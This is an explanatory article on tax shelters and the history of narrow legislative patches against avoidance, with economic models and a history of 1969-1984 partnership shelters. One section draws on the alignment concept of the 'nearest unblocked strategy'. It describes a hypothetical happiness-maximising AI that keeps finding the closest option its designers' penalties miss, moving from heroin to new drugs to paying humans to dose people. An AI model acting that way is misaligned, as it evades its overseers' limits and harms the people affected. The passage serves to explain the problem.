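# Tax shelters and the cycle of legislative patches against avoidance

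## Tax avoidance, shelters and the problem of patching

Tax avoidance means cutting a tax bill by relying openly on the wording of the law, whereas tax evasion means escaping tax by hiding or falsifying the facts. A tax shelter is an arrangement whose main return comes from tax savings on income earned elsewhere. For example, a surgeon might buy a share in a cattle herd and deduct the herd's paper losses from her fees. The US Congress began passing a series of laws against shelters in 1969. Taxpayers and their advisers have repeatedly responded to new prohibitions with new schemes, sometimes changing little except the prohibited detail.

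### Avoidance, evasion and planning

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, distinguishes avoidance from evasion by whether the taxpayer was candid. A passage in its staff manual, *Avoidance Distinguished from Evasion* (2008), describes the avoider as someone who "does not conceal or misrepresent", but shapes events to lower the tax and then discloses them fully. Evasion involves deceit and, unlike avoidance, is a crime.

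Avoidance is harder to distinguish from ordinary planning. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, bases the distinction on what Parliament intended. Under HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process*, an internal manual, a worker who pays into a pension and claims the relief is planning, because Parliament meant people to use the relief that way. Someone who bends the rules to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended" is avoiding tax, often through artificial transactions that serve no other purpose. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, points out that the law has no single definition of avoidance, and that if it had one, Parliament could ban the practice. Tax statutes have to refer instead to things an inspector can check, such as a date, a legal form or a ratio of debt to equity. These are proxies for what the legislature cares about, and avoiders look for cases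 where the proxy doesn't match it.

Official estimates suggest that avoidance is a small part of Britain's unpaid tax. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put it at £0.7 billion for the 2023–24 tax year, about 1 percent of the tax gap (the difference between tax due and tax paid), against 14 percent for evasion. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) raised the estimate of the whole gap for 2023–24 from £46.8 billion to £52.8 billion and put the 2024–25 gap at £59.2 billion, with evasion at 12 percent. The avoidance figure is uncertain because HMRC bases its breakdown of the gap partly on assumptions and expert judgement. HMRC also counts disputes over legal interpretation separately, at 12 percent in 2023–24, and a taxpayer defending an aggressive scheme might well describe the argument as one about legal interpretation.

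### The vocabulary, with one example

In 1983, the top rate of income tax in the United States was 50 percent, and the top rate on long-term capital gains was 20 percent. Consider the example of a dentist whose marginal rate, the rate on the last dollar she earned, was 50 percent. A $1,000 deduction would save her $500 because it reduced her taxable income, while a $1,000 credit would save her the full $1,000 because it reduced the tax itself.

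She now buys an asset for $100,000, putting in $10,000 of her own money and borrowing $90,000. The law generally treats borrowed money like her own, so her basis, the amount she is treated as having invested in the asset, starts at $100,000. Depreciation is a yearly deduction for the value that the asset is presumed to lose. If the statutory schedule allows her to deduct $30,000 in the first year, she saves $15,000 of tax on her earnings as a dentist and her basis falls to $70,000, even though the asset may have lost no value. *Background on Tax Shelters* (1983), a pamphlet by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, uses these amounts to explain leverage. Because she borrowed most of the purchase money, her tax saving in the first year is larger than the cash she put in.

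In the second year she sells the asset for the same $100,000. Her gain is the price less her basis, or $30,000. If the law taxes it at 50 percent, she pays $15,000 and has only delayed the tax by a year. This is deferral, which the Joint Committee on Taxation likened to an interest-free loan from the government. At 10 percent interest, $15,000 payable in a year costs about $13,600 today, so the delay is worth about $1,400. She can delay the tax for a second year by moving the income into another shelter when the first one ends, which would raise the total value of the delay to about $2,600.

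If the law treats her gain as a capital gain, she pays only 20 percent, or $6,000, and keeps the other $9,000 for good. Tax lawyers call this conversion. By 1983 Congress had written "recapture" rules, which tax some gains of this kind at ordinary rates, but the rules did not cover every shelter.

The dentist also pays $9,000 in interest for the year, at 10 percent on the $90,000 loan, so before tax she has lost $9,000 on an asset whose price did not change. But conversion gains her $9,000 and deducting the interest saves her $4,500, which leaves her $4,500 ahead after tax. The law professor Michael Graetz defined a tax shelter as "a deal done by very smart people" that would be "very stupid" if not for tax.

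Some tax shelters use incentives that Congress adopted deliberately, such as accelerated depreciation. Others rely on tax savings that Congress did not intend, or on inflating a deduction beyond its proper amount.

### The participants

The Treasury Department's *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999) includes Graetz's definition and describes the market after large companies had become customers. Some companies had begun to treat their tax departments as profit centres and to compare their effective tax rates, the ratio of tax to profit, with their competitors' rates. A company that had lowered its rate with one shelter then felt pressure to find others to keep the rate low.

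Promoters design schemes and sell them to many clients. Their fees can be very high. In one litigated case, the transaction cost about $24.8 million, or 26.5 percent of the tax the company expected to save. Many schemes also need a party for which the tax does not matter, such as a foreign or tax-exempt entity, to receive the taxable income on paper in return for a fee.

The legislature writes the tax statute, and the tax authority examines returns and challenges schemes. The courts settle the disputes, and in some cases they look past a transaction's form to its substance. In the Treasury Department's view, they do this inconsistently, which lets the boldest taxpayers choose the most favourable opinions. The courts are also slow to work through the cases that a popular scheme produces. During 1982, the number of shelter cases waiting in the US Tax Court rose from 10,522 to 15,693.

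### The patch cycle

The cycle begins with a rule that relies on a proxy. Legislatures want an income tax to fall on economic income, roughly how much richer a person has become over the year, but measuring it exactly would mean valuing every asset every year. The US tax code instead uses simpler conventions. One of these, realization, uses the sale of an asset as a proxy for the gain, so a woman whose shares have doubled in value generally owes no tax on the increase until she sells them.

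Next, someone finds a gap. The owner of the shares can borrow against them for cash, or buy a financial contract that locks in today's price for safety. She then has much of what a sale would have given her, without selling. The Treasury Department called the simplifying conventions a major source of shelter activity.

A tax shelter spreads once a promoter turns it into a product. In the 1990s promoters made prospective clients sign confidentiality agreements, some of which required million-dollar payments if the client disclosed the idea. These agreements kept rivals from copying the shelter and delayed the government in discovering it. Shelters could sell quickly. One investment bank reportedly created almost $8 billion of "fast-pay" preferred stock within a few months. This form of financing was meant to let companies deduct repayments of principal as well as interest.

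The tax authority learns of the scheme late, since its examiners may not look at a corporate return until years after the company filed it. The government then adopts a patch, a rule change made to stop an avoidance strategy that officials have already seen. Treasury economists estimated that one patch, a 1998 law against a product that banks used to claim a permanent exclusion for interest income, would save $34 billion over ten years. In the few years before mid-1999, Congress adopted nearly thirty narrow provisions against perceived abuses.

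After Congress closes one shelter, taxpayers look for another. In a straddle, an investor takes two opposite positions so that one gains about what the other loses. The investor sells the losing position in December to claim the loss and sells the winning one in January. Congress acted against straddles in 1981 but made an exception for short-term stock options. Two years later, the Joint Committee on Taxation reported that straddles in those options had become widely used. When he was deputy secretary of the Treasury, Lawrence Summers compared legislating against shelters to painting the Brooklyn Bridge, where one section needs attention as soon as the painters finish another.

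The Treasury Department also complained that each patch lengthens the tax code and can supply material for new shelters. It added that a statute against one scheme may suggest that the courts' general doctrines were too weak to stop it, and that promoters have a reason to sell quickly before a patch arrives because they expect it to apply only to later transactions. The department made these complaints while urging Congress to replace case-by-case fixes with a general standard. Critics replied that its definition of avoidance was broad enough to discourage legitimate business, but that criticism concerns the proposed standard and does not refute the department's description of the cycle.

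### Nearest unblocked strategy

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call the option a search reaches after a patch the "nearest unblocked strategy". The term comes from an entry of that name on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Suppose a system searches for the option that scores best on some criterion and chooses X, which the designers do not want. They add a penalty P that they believe covers everything objectionable about X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most like X that does not trigger P.

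The entry describes this as happening in rounds. In the first round, the system has a criterion U₁ and settles on X₁. The designers add a penalty P₁, a large negative number for the options they mean to exclude, so the criterion becomes U₂ = U₁ + P₁. Behaviour now looks acceptable. Later the system grows more capable and can consider new options. The best of these under U₂ is X₂, which differs from X₁ by about the minimum needed to escape P₁, and the designers have to write P₂.

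Arbital gives the example of an imaginary AI system whose goal is to produce human happiness, and which plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, and the system turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it considers inventing one that is not on the list. They penalise the AI for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and it plans first to build a separate machine to do it and then to pay humans to do it. The system needs no particular liking for drugs to behave this way, just as the dentist has no particular attachment to the asset she bought. An earlier draft of *Nearest unblocked strategy* points out that blocking the top-ranked options just moves the next one up.

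Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect the problem, and each has a counterpart in tax:

- The system chooses by results, so whatever recommended X will tend to recommend its neighbours. Taxpayers who compare after-tax returns choose in the same way.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In tic-tac-toe a designer could check every square, but nobody can list every contract that two parties might sign.
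- The designers cannot state exactly what they value. Chess escapes endless patching because a programmer can define a win precisely. The tax code has no equally exact measure of economic income.

The entry says that people who obey the letter of the law very often respond to a ban by moving to something that barely evades it. It cites no cases and warns that people are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. The claim about people can be tested against the history of tax shelters, but finding out how far AI systems behave the same way requires experiments.

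One commenter on the entry doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because maximising a stated quantity minus a list of exceptions looks so hopeless that sensible engineers would choose another design. Legislatures have less freedom to start again. Brennan and Schizer (2024) note in *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* that a tax on consumption, or a yearly tax on changes in the market value of assets, could in principle remove the inconsistencies that tax planners exploit. Both reforms face serious political and administrative obstacles, so Congress usually patches the existing law instead. They argue that these patches are often ineffective or even counterproductive, because they complicate the law and catch unwary taxpayers while well-advised ones adjust their plans.

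### Ending avoidance or moving it

Some patches end a kind of avoidance and others only move it, and the wording of a patch does not determine which happens. David Schizer's *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001) compares two US rules that share the same statutory language. Section 1259 of the tax code covers investors who use a contract to shed the risk of an asset that has risen in value without selling it. Section 1260 covers investors who hold a contract that tracks a hedge fund, instead of the fund itself, so that they can report its short-term gains as long-term gains and pay a lower rate. In theory, a fairly modest change to the economics of the deal gets around either rule. Investors commonly made that change to escape section 1259, but they rarely did so under section 1260, because securities dealers could not supply the contract they needed.

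Schizer calls such an obstacle a friction, meaning a cost or constraint outside the tax law that makes a strategy less attractive. Frictions may not last, or may not block every route. In 2024 Brennan and Schizer reported that taxpayers had found ways to plan around section 1260 too, and that billions of dollars were at stake in a pending case about it. How well a patch appears to have worked therefore depends partly on how long after its enactment one judges it.

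Legislatures and tax authorities have tried many measures besides narrow patches. They have written rules for whole categories of income, lowered tax rates so that avoidance saves less, published lists of known schemes and required people to disclose new ones. They have also applied tests of a transaction's purpose, changed how the law values assets, and coordinated their rules across borders. Some now impose a minimum tax on multinationals, regardless of how they reduced their tax, and some penalise promoters of avoidance schemes.

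## Where avoidance opportunities come from

The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (1985) that most ways of avoiding income tax, however complicated they look, combine a few simple operations. A taxpayer can postpone the tax, move income to somebody who pays a lower rate, or convert heavily taxed income into a kind that is taxed lightly.

### Stiglitz's three principles

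Deferral, or postponing a tax, can remove most of the tax's present value over a long period. Suppose a woman owns shares and would owe $10,000 of tax if she sold them today. If she waits thirty years and can earn 5 percent a year after tax, she needs to set aside only about $2,300 now to pay the same bill. In the United States, the income tax on the gain disappears if she still owns the shares when she dies, because her heirs' basis becomes the market value at her death.

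Arbitrage between people depends on a difference in their tax rates. Suppose a father with a marginal rate of 40 percent borrows from his adult daughter, whose rate is 10 percent, and pays her $10,000 in interest. If he can deduct the interest, he saves $4,000 in tax and she owes $1,000. The family is $3,000 better off, although the money has only moved within it. They can save more by enlarging the loan until their marginal rates are equal. Strangers can make the same arrangement and split the saving.

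One taxpayer can arbitrage between kinds of income alone. The dentist's conversion was an example, but the arbitrage doesn't require depreciation. Suppose an investor borrows $100,000 at 8 percent and buys an asset that also grows by 8 percent a year. The $8,000 of interest costs her $4,800 after she deducts it at 40 percent. She sells the asset after a year, pays 20 percent tax on the $8,000 gain and keeps $6,400. She makes $1,600 after tax, although the deal earned nothing before tax and she invested none of her own money.

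Real schemes combine these operations. The hedge fund contracts that Congress targeted in section 1260 used all of them, as Brennan and Schizer explain. A securities dealer bought the interest in the fund and promised to pay the investor its return some years later. The contract turned short-term gains into long-term ones and postponed the tax, which an investor in the fund itself owes every year. Dealers are taxed every year at ordinary rates on all their gains and losses, so the dealer's loss on the contract offset its income from the fund, and it did not owe the tax in the investor's place.

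### Why the income tax still raises money

Nothing in these examples limits the size of the loan. An employee with a salary of $120,000 could borrow $1.5 million at 8 percent and buy an asset growing at the same rate. Deducting her $120,000 of interest for the year would reduce her taxable income to zero. The asset would also grow by $120,000, but she would owe no tax on the growth because she has not sold. She could borrow against the asset to pay the interest and spend her whole salary.

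In a perfect capital market, anyone could borrow any amount at the going rate and get rid of risk at no cost. Stiglitz showed that an astute taxpayer in such a market could escape income tax entirely, without bearing risk or changing what she consumes. He argued that the tax still raises money because real markets are far from perfect. Banks won't lend a taxpayer far more than her salary can support to buy an asset whose growth is uncertain, and trading costs money. Tax law also restricts deductions for interest and capital losses. Stiglitz concluded that economists who assume perfect markets and fully rational taxpayers when they study taxes may get misleading answers.

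Large companies borrow cheaply and employ good advisers, so their restraint in using shelters is harder to explain. Slemrod (2004), in *The Economics of Corporate Tax Selfishness*, reports a contractor's estimate for the IRS that abusive shelters cost between $14.5 billion and $18.4 billion in 1999. By comparison, companies paid $142.4 billion of income tax voluntarily and on time for 2001. The shelter estimate is rough, and officials thought the contractor's work was better at predicting which returns contained shelters than at measuring the loss. Even so, companies seem to have used shelters much less than they could have. The law professor David Weisbach called this the "undersheltering puzzle".

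Something must limit how much companies use tax shelters. Slemrod points out that, when deciding whether to evade tax, a company with diversified shareholders should act as if it were indifferent to risk. It would then evade either all of its tax or none, unless something such as the chance of detection rose as it evaded more. The same reasoning applies to shelters.

Desai and Dharmapala (2004), in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and High Powered Incentives*, suggest that managers who build opaque structures to hide profit from the tax authority can also use them to hide profit from shareholders, so shareholders may prefer less sheltering even though more would raise after-tax profit. They tested this on 658 American firms over 1993–2002. Pay tied to the share price should encourage managers to cut the company's tax, but it should also discourage them from diverting profit to themselves. If diversion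 and sheltering go together, sheltering may also fall. On average, sheltering fell when incentive pay rose, but in well-governed firms, where managers had less to divert to begin with, the effect was negligible or slightly positive. These results fit the explanation, but sheltering was measured indirectly, as the part of the gap between profit reported to shareholders and taxable income that accounting accruals did not explain. Shelters are only one possible cause of that gap.

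### Drawing lines

Stiglitz's operations depend on differences in tax treatment, and an income tax creates these wherever it sorts transactions into categories. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, describes how such differences commonly arise. Ordinary voting shares are clearly equity and a short-term loan with regular interest is clearly debt, but a continuous range of instruments lies between them. Because a company can deduct interest but not dividends, the law has to draw a line somewhere in that range, and the instruments just on either side of it will be close substitutes. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, note that two people in nearly the same situation can owe quite different amounts because they fall on opposite sides of a line.

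In the 1990s bankers sold a security called Monthly Income Preferred Stock, which counted as debt for tax purposes and as preferred stock for almost every other purpose. It largely replaced ordinary preferred stock.

The purpose of a tax category often does not settle where its boundary belongs. The usual reasons for taxing a gain only when the asset is sold are that the asset may be hard to value and the owner may have no cash. Neither reason applies to shares traded on an exchange, yet the rule covers them. A judge therefore cannot use these reasons to decide whether an owner who has kept her shares but shed all their risk should count as having sold.

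Abolishing tax categories would end avoidance at the lines between them, but officials can usually only move a line. Weisbach (2000) starts from this constraint in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*. He advises judging each possible line by its effects on behaviour and cost, and a line that people find hard to cross will often do better.

His main example is the boundary between corporations, whose profits the United States taxes twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxes once. The Treasury Department used to apply a test with four factors, including whether the business had centralised management and unlimited life. Lawyers met the test by adjusting documents. For instance, a limited liability company could avoid having unlimited life by providing that a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve it, even though the members could still agree to carry on. These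 adjustments cost substantial fees and raised no tax. In 1996 the department dropped the four factors and, roughly speaking, based the distinction on whether a business was publicly traded. A business that needs the stock market cannot easily give it up to save tax. But the new rules let most other businesses choose their classification, and companies soon used this choice to create entities that were corporations under foreign law and partnerships under American law. By 1998 the department was trying to restrict these entities.

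Weisbach extended the argument in *Ten Truths About Tax Shelters* (2002). He regards a shelter as an unintended gap in the tax base, the income that the tax covers. Closing the gap broadens the base, and the government should keep closing gaps until the benefit of the last closure equals its cost. The benefit includes revenue that the government would otherwise raise in a more harmful way, and what taxpayers save on tax planning. The cost includes drafting, audits, litigation, damage to ordinary business deals, and what taxpayers spend on getting around the new rule. On this view, whether a transaction counts as a "shelter" doesn't matter.

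The official tax rate may itself be wrong. Brennan and Schizer imagine an activity with an official rate of 40 percent, on which planning has cut the effective rate to 25 percent. If 25 percent is about right, stopping the planning makes matters worse. They argue that the legislature should usually lower the rate directly in such a case, since planning costs money and mainly helps people who can afford good advice.

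### A model of substitution

Much of this argument fits into a small model. Let t be the tax rate, L(s) the income that strategy s shelters, and c(s) everything the strategy costs the taxpayer, including fees, risk and inconvenience. She picks the strategy with the largest value of

tL(s) − c(s),

or simply pays the tax if no strategy has a positive value.

Suppose a taxpayer has an income of 100 and the tax rate is 40 percent. Strategy 1 shelters all 100 at a cost of 5, so she gains 40 − 5 = 35. Strategy 2 shelters 90 at a cost of 8, so she would gain 36 − 8 = 28. She uses strategy 1 and pays no tax. When the legislature bans it, she moves to strategy 2 and pays 4 in tax on the remaining 10. The ban therefore recovers 4 of the 40 she had avoided and raises her planning costs by 3.

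If strategy 2 costs 40 instead of 8, it costs more than the 36 of tax it would save her. After the same ban, she therefore stops avoiding tax and pays the full 40 in tax. She also no longer spends 5 on planning.

These numbers illustrate Weisbach's test. In the first case, the ban makes the taxpayer 7 worse off and raises 4, so each dollar raised costs her $1.75. In the second, she is 35 worse off and the government gains 40, so each dollar raised costs her about 88 cents. Neither figure includes the government's own expenses.

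The cost of the substitute matters most near the point of indifference, which here is 36. If strategy 2 cost 35, she would still use it, and the ban would recover the same 4 as before but add 30 in planning costs. Making a substitute more expensive can therefore be worse than leaving it cheap, unless the increase is large enough to stop people from using it.

Brennan and Schizer expect that after a ban some taxpayers will "double down" on a costlier version of the forbidden deal while others give up and accept the unfavourable treatment. If half the taxpayers in the example can use strategy 2 for 8 and the other half would have to pay 40, the ban recovers an average of 22 per person. Total planning costs fall if fewer than five in eight taxpayers double down.

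Much of c(s) consists of frictions. In their textbook *Taxes and Business Strategy* (1992), Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson distinguished frictions, which are costs that arise in markets, from restrictions, which the tax authority imposes. They held that without frictions and restrictions, unlimited tax arbitrage would be possible. *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* counts transaction costs and financial accounting as frictions, since a deal that saves tax may also lower the profit a company reports to investors.

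*Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* (Gentry and Schizer, 2003) provides some evidence on the size of these costs. It examines 61 public offerings of exchangeable securities between 1993 and 2001, which raised $24 billion. The owner of shares that have risen in value can use such a security to shed risk without selling the shares. The offerings had high non-tax costs, which helps explain why taxpayers often preferred private contracts with derivatives dealers.

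A legislature rarely knows the cost, c(s), of a strategy nobody has needed yet. Data on how people respond to taxes offer limited help. In *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation*, Slemrod includes the cost of avoidance in the taxpayer's decision and finds that researchers generally cannot separate its effect on observed responses from other influences unless they can observe something that determines the cost.

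Unlike a ban, a cut in tax rates, such as the one in 1986, reduces the value of every avoidance strategy at once, including those that nobody has found yet.

### Successive gaps and closures

If the legislature also bans strategy 2, taxpayers may turn to a third. In this example, strategy 3 shelters 60 at a cost of 12, and strategy 2 again costs 8.

| Strategies banned | Taxpayer's choice | Tax paid | Planning cost | Net gain from planning |
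|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strategy 1 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | Strategy 2 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 and 2 | Strategy 3 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Pay the tax | 40 | 0 | 0 |

After two bans, the government has recovered less than half the tax, and planning costs have more than doubled. The third ban recovers the rest and eliminates the planning costs. If no further bans are needed, someone who assessed the policy after only two would judge it too harshly.

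Avoidance may continue after these bans, because taxpayers search for new strategies. Curry, Hill and Parisi (2007), in *Creating Failures in the Market for Tax Planning*, argue that closing gaps makes them search harder. The table shows how bans increase the reward for searching. While strategy 1 is legal, finding a second strategy just as good is worth nothing to this taxpayer, since she can shelter the same income only once. After the first ban, finding one would be worth 7 to her (35 minus 28), and after all three bans it would be worth 35.

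Curry and colleagues assume that the government wants to minimise the sum of lost revenue and the resources people waste on planning, and that each further dollar of lost revenue does more harm than the last. They conclude that even a government able to find and close every gap should only narrow them, because at some point the extra searching costs more than the revenue is worth. They explain their reasoning in words and leave the mathematics to a companion paper, *Optimal Government Responses to Tax Planning*.

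The conclusion depends heavily on who is looking for new schemes. A taxpayer who has already sheltered her income has little reason to look further, but a promoter can sell a new scheme to everyone whom the old one does not suit. Curry and colleagues recognise this motive, and their other proposal, aimed partly at it, is that governments should deliberately make the market for tax planning work badly, for example by letting inventors patent tax strategies so that fewer people could use them. Congress instead effectively barred such patents in 2011.

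### Gaps that come from wording

Stiglitz and Weisbach both begin with economic differences that the law treats inconsistently. Other opportunities seem to come from how the rules are drafted. In 1969 Congress authorised the Treasury Department to write regulations distinguishing debt from equity, which the department proposed in 1980. Before the regulations took effect, investment bankers designed a note, known as an ARCN, that qualified as debt under them. In Weisbach's account, no court would previously have called it debt. The department withdrew the regulations and abandoned the project.

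The theory can account for this case. The wording determined the note's form, but the bankers had a reason to design it only because companies can deduct interest but not dividends. If the law taxed debt and equity alike, a badly drafted definition of debt would have been of little use to them.

Taxpayers could exploit other drafting errors even under a tax with a single rate for everyone and every kind of income. For example, a partnership rule might add to a partner's basis whatever she contributes but fail to subtract a debt that the partnership takes over from her at the same time. If she contributes $1 million of cash together with an obligation to pay out $990,000, her share is worth $10,000 but her basis is $1 million. When she sells, she claims a loss of $990,000 that nobody has suffered. The scheme needs no second taxpayer, no postponement and no favoured kind of income. Describing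 it as a difference in treatment between real and imaginary losses would not have helped anyone find the error beforehand.

The model covers such a strategy once someone has discovered it, because the strategy has an L and a c like any other. But the model does not explain how many strategies a given text permits, which depends on the text's wording as well as on the economics.

More precise measurement does not remove the problem either. The government has begun to use "delta", the change in a contract's value when the price of the underlying asset moves by a dollar, to decide whether a contract is too much like owning the asset. Brennan and Schizer show that a taxpayer can manipulate delta by adding a contingency, such as one that ends the contract if the price reaches a certain level. They propose comparing the values of the two investments instead, and discuss how taxpayers might try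 to manipulate that test as well.

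## Limited partnership shelters and the piecemeal fixes of 1969 to 1984

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Americans who bought a tax shelter usually bought a share in a limited partnership. A general partner ran the business and was liable for its debts, while limited partners put up most of the money and could lose no more than they had invested. Brokers earned their highest commissions on these shares and promoted them heavily. *What Happened to Limited Partnerships?* (Knight and Knight, 1997) reports that shares in private partnerships cost $20,000 to $150,000, while other shares cost about $10,000 and some as little as $2,000. Congress passed several laws against these shelters between 1969 and 1984, but the market kept growing.

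### How the shelter worked

A partnership pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to the partners, who report them on their own returns. A partner could deduct losses from her other income only up to her basis in the partnership, but that basis could include part of the partnership's debt.

The most useful loans were nonrecourse, which means that the lender can seize the asset if the borrower defaults but cannot claim the borrower's other property. The Joint Committee on Taxation explained that Treasury regulations divided a nonrecourse debt among all the partners according to their shares of the profit. A limited partner got little or no basis from an ordinary loan, because the general partner had to repay it. She could therefore deduct more if the loan was nonrecourse. If ten limited partners each paid in $2,500 and shared the profits equally, and the partnership took out a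 $75,000 nonrecourse loan, each had a basis of $10,000.

*Tax Shelters and Passive Losses after the Tax Reform Act of 1986* (Samwick 1996) works through a simple real estate shelter under the law before 1986. An investor with a 50 percent tax rate buys a $100,000 property with $25,000 down and a 12 percent mortgage. He deducts the cost of the property in equal parts over 18 years.

| First year | Amount |
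|---|---|
| Rent | $8,000 |
| Mortgage interest | −$9,000 |
| Property tax | −$2,000 |
| Depreciation | −$5,556 |
| Taxable result | −$8,556 |

The loss saves him $4,278 of tax on his other income. Depreciation uses no cash, so his cash shortfall for the year, including $750 of mortgage principal, is only $3,750. The tax saving covers that shortfall and leaves him $528.

The property gains 8 percent a year in value, and after five years he sells it for $146,933. Depreciation has reduced his basis to $72,222, so his gain is $74,711. The law excluded 60 percent of a long-term capital gain from tax, which made his effective rate 20 percent and his bill $14,942. His after-tax return over the five years is 21.88 percent a year. Without an income tax, the same investment would return about 17 percent. Johnson (1995), in *What's a Tax Shelter?*, proposes defining a shelter as an investment that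 is worth more after tax than before it.

Part of the advantage comes from conversion. Over five years the investor deducts $27,778 of depreciation, which saves him about $13,900 in tax. The deductions increase his gain by the same amount when he sells, but the tax on that part is only about $5,600. The recapture rules did not prevent this, because for real estate they applied only to investors who used an accelerated schedule.

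The shelter could also make a poor investment worthwhile. Suppose a property rises in value by only 4 percent a year and brings in rent of 6 percent after property tax. It earns about 10 percent, less than the 12 percent interest on the mortgage. Without an income tax, the investor would make about 5 percent a year on his cash, but under the old law he made 12.26 percent. Johnson blames such incentives for office buildings that developers put up just for the tax benefits.

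Equipment shelters added the investment tax credit, which returned up to 10 percent of an asset's cost in the year of purchase. Partnerships bought barges, boxcars and shipping containers, which were unlikely to become obsolete, and leased them to companies that had too little taxable income to use the tax benefits themselves. In Samwick's example, a $1,000 credit on $10,000 of equipment raises the investor's return from 5.64 to 8.22 percent a year. If the partnership borrows half the price, the credit is still $1,000, because it depends on the equipment's cost rather than the investor's cash, and it raises the return from 6.81 to 14.38 percent.

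Cattle feeding offered only deferral. In one deal from November 1979, an investor could buy a young steer for $520, spend $252 on fattening it and lock in a sale price of $797 for the following April. He deducted the $252 in 1979 and reported $277 of ordinary income in 1980. Since the delay lasted only a few months, the deal mainly suited people who expected a lower tax rate the next year, such as those about to retire.

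### Farms and the minimum tax, 1969

Farmers could immediately deduct many costs that other businesses had to spread over years, such as the cost of raising a breeding herd. When they sold the animals, they paid tax at the capital gains rate. In 1969 Congress required investors with large farm losses to keep an account of them and treat some of their later gains as ordinary income. This reduced the conversion of ordinary income into capital gains but left the early deductions in place, so it did not affect cattle feeding, which involved no capital gain. Senator Lee Metcalf had proposed limiting the farm losses that people could deduct from other income. Nearly half the Senate nominally supported him, but the administration did not, and the proposal failed.

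Davenport (1988) argues in *Farm Taxation* that the 1969 law "operated as an advertising announcement" because it drew investors' attention to farm shelters without closing them. Farm syndicates raised over $1 billion in the first four years of the 1970s, about a sixth of all shelter offerings. The timing fits his account, but he gives no sales figures from before 1969, and inflation also made farmland attractive to people who could deduct their interest.

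Some farmers asked Congress for protection from the new investors. Florida citrus growers, alarmed by the groves that a Coca-Cola subsidiary was planting, persuaded Congress to stop investors from immediately deducting the cost of developing a grove. Almond growers got the same rule in 1970. Syndicates planted other crops. They planted so many vineyards in California that they endangered the grape industry, and then they planted pistachios and kiwi fruit.

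The 1969 law also created a minimum tax on income that benefited from certain tax preferences. The tax was 10 percent of the amount by which a person's preferences exceeded her regular tax plus $30,000. Someone with $100,000 of preferences who already paid $40,000 in regular tax owed another $3,000. Congress raised the rate to 15 percent in 1976 and cut the exemption, but in 1978 it greatly reduced the minimum tax on capital gains.

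### Borrowed money, 1976 and 1978

In 1976 Congress limited the deductions investors could take using nonrecourse debt. Under the new at-risk rules, an investor could deduct losses only up to the amount she stood to lose, roughly her own contribution plus any loans she was personally liable to repay. The dentist who put $10,000 into a $100,000 asset and borrowed the rest could have deducted only $10,000 of her $30,000 depreciation if the loan was nonrecourse. The rules at first covered farming, oil and gas, films and equipment leasing. In 1978 Congress extended them to almost every other activity except real estate.

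Real estate also escaped a broader restriction in the 1976 bill, a limit on artificial accounting losses that would have stopped investors from using losses created by generous accounting rules to offset unrelated income. Negotiators from the two houses deleted the limit for real property, according to a Treasury Department memorandum (1976).

Samwick, drawing on the legal scholar Theodore Sims, argues that the at-risk rules also targeted the wrong feature of the loans. An outside bank has little reason to lend more than an asset is worth, even if the loan is nonrecourse, but a promoter who sells the asset on credit may be happy to do so. In Sims's example, a promoter makes a teakettle for $750 and sells it for $1,000 in cash plus a $2,000 note. The buyer claims depreciation on $3,000. The promoter has a paper gain of $2,250, but under the instalment sale rules he at first pays tax on only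 a third of it, because he has received a third of the price. As long as his tax rate is below 33 percent, this initial tax is less than his real profit of $250.

The note can make the buyer personally liable, which satisfies the at-risk rules, while both sides understand that the promoter will never collect. When the buyer defaults, she has to report the unpaid $2,000 as income, but by then she has delayed her tax for years. A larger note would have delayed more tax. Samwick calculates that adding $30,000 of such debt to his $10,000 equipment lease raises the return from 8.22 to 43.08 percent, mostly because it also multiplies the tax credit. Sims proposed denying deductions based on debt owed to the seller, but not those based on ordinary bank loans. Congress did not address the seller's side of the arrangement until 1987.

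The at-risk rules did deter some investors. Promoters had told them that nobody would enforce the personal guarantees, but Davenport reports that in the hard times of the early 1980s some creditors threatened to enforce them or did so. A few such cases frightened other investors away. The guarantee had become a friction because investors now risked losing real money.

In 1976 Congress also limited farm syndicates' deductions for prepaid feed and made them spread the cost of developing groves, orchards and vineyards. Promoters moved to jojoba and guayule, two desert shrubs, and argued that these did not grow in groves, orchards or vineyards. In 1985 some guayule promoters proposed to harvest the shrub by flooding the fields and collecting what floated, without having asked whether guayule floats. The Tax Court accepted the promoters' argument for jojoba in 1987.

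In the first four years of the 1980s, investors put over $48 billion into tax shelters of all kinds, of which farm syndicates raised less than a third of a billion. Davenport attributes the decline in farm shelters partly to the 1976 rules and partly to the farm recession, frauds in livestock shelters and the growing attraction of real estate. The rules therefore seem to have helped reduce farm shelters without reducing sheltering overall.

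### Straddles and faster depreciation, 1981

The 1981 tax act restricted straddles and enlarged several other shelters. For commodity futures, Congress ended the delay between the loss and the matching gain by taxing investors as if they had sold their contracts on the last day of each year. It treated 60 percent of the gain as long-term, which produced a top rate of 32 percent. For most other straddles, Congress postponed the loss until the investor recognised the gain.

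Congress exempted short-term stock options and hedging, in which a business protects itself against price changes in its ordinary trade. The Joint Committee on Taxation reported in 1983 that taxpayers were trying to present other transactions as hedges to claim ordinary losses.

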